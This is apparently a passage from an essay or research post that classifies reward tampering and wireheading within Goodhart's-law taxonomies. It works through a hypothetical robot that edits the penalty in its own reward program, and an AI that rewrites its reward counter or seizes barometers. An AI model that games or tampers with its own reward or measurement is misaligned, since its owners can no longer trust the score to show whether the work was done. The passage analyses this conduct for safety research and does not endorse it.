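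Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish causal from adversarial Goodhart partly by who breaks the metric. In the causal type it is the "regulator" who chose the metric, and in the adversarial type it is an agent with other goals. Their example of the teacher who changes grades is causal only if the teacher is the regulator. So whether the robot's edit is causal depends on whether the robot is the owner's instrument or a separate party, which is again a question of where to draw a boundary.

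Their "cobra effect" probably describes the case best. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator uses an incentive to add the metric M to whatever the agent already wanted:

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + M$$

A robot built only to maximise its score had no earlier goal, so its only goal is M. In the ordinary cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant. The penalty in the reward program is one such cause, since it stays constant until the robot edits it. Manheim and Garrabrant list the cobra effect under adversarial Goodhart but describe what the agent does as causal Goodhart through metric manipulation. The two classifications are compatible, since "adversarial" describes who made the edit and "causal"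 describes how it works.

Mateusz sorts Goodhart problems by the mistake behind them, which may concern the structure of the causal diagram, the functions that connect its variables, or the randomness in it. The mistaken party may have learned the diagram wrongly, or the world may have changed since. The diagram may also be wrong only because the party's own action had effects it left out, which he calls a non-interference failure. When the robot edits the penalty, the owner is mistaken about structure, though the robot need not be mistaken about anything. The owner's diagram lacks the arrow from the robot's action to the reward program.

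However, his translation into the four older types assigns regressional Goodhart to cases in which an intervention affects the measure both directly and through the target. This is odd because a robot that sweeps a little and also edits its penalty would fit that description, and regressional Goodhart was supposed to be the most harmless type.

*Defining AI wireheading* treats wireheading as a distinct category within Goodhart's law, in which an AI manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards the goal, so that the channel no longer measures the goal. Its example is an AI that has to raise the air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, seizes the world's barometers or builds a small pressurised dome around each of them. If it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its owners badly but is not wireheading, because it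 has acted on something as large as the goal itself. There is no sharp line between the cases, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet.

A separate name for tampering is useful, even if the edits also fit an existing Goodhart type, because the remedies differ from those for a badly chosen proxy. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* lists remedies for a badly chosen proxy that make the agent take the proxy less literally, such as adding uncertainty about what the designer meant. The remedies for tampering change the causal graph so that the agent has no incentive to interfere. This difference supports one side of an exchange in the post's comments, where one commenter asks why anyone should separate wireheading from other reward hacking, since they think the remedies are the same, and another replies that they might not be.

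Some edits aren't Goodhart problems. If the robot overwrites its policy weights and stops entering the kitchen, the floor may get dirtier and the score may fall too. The proxy still tracks the goal, and the low score correctly shows that something has gone wrong.
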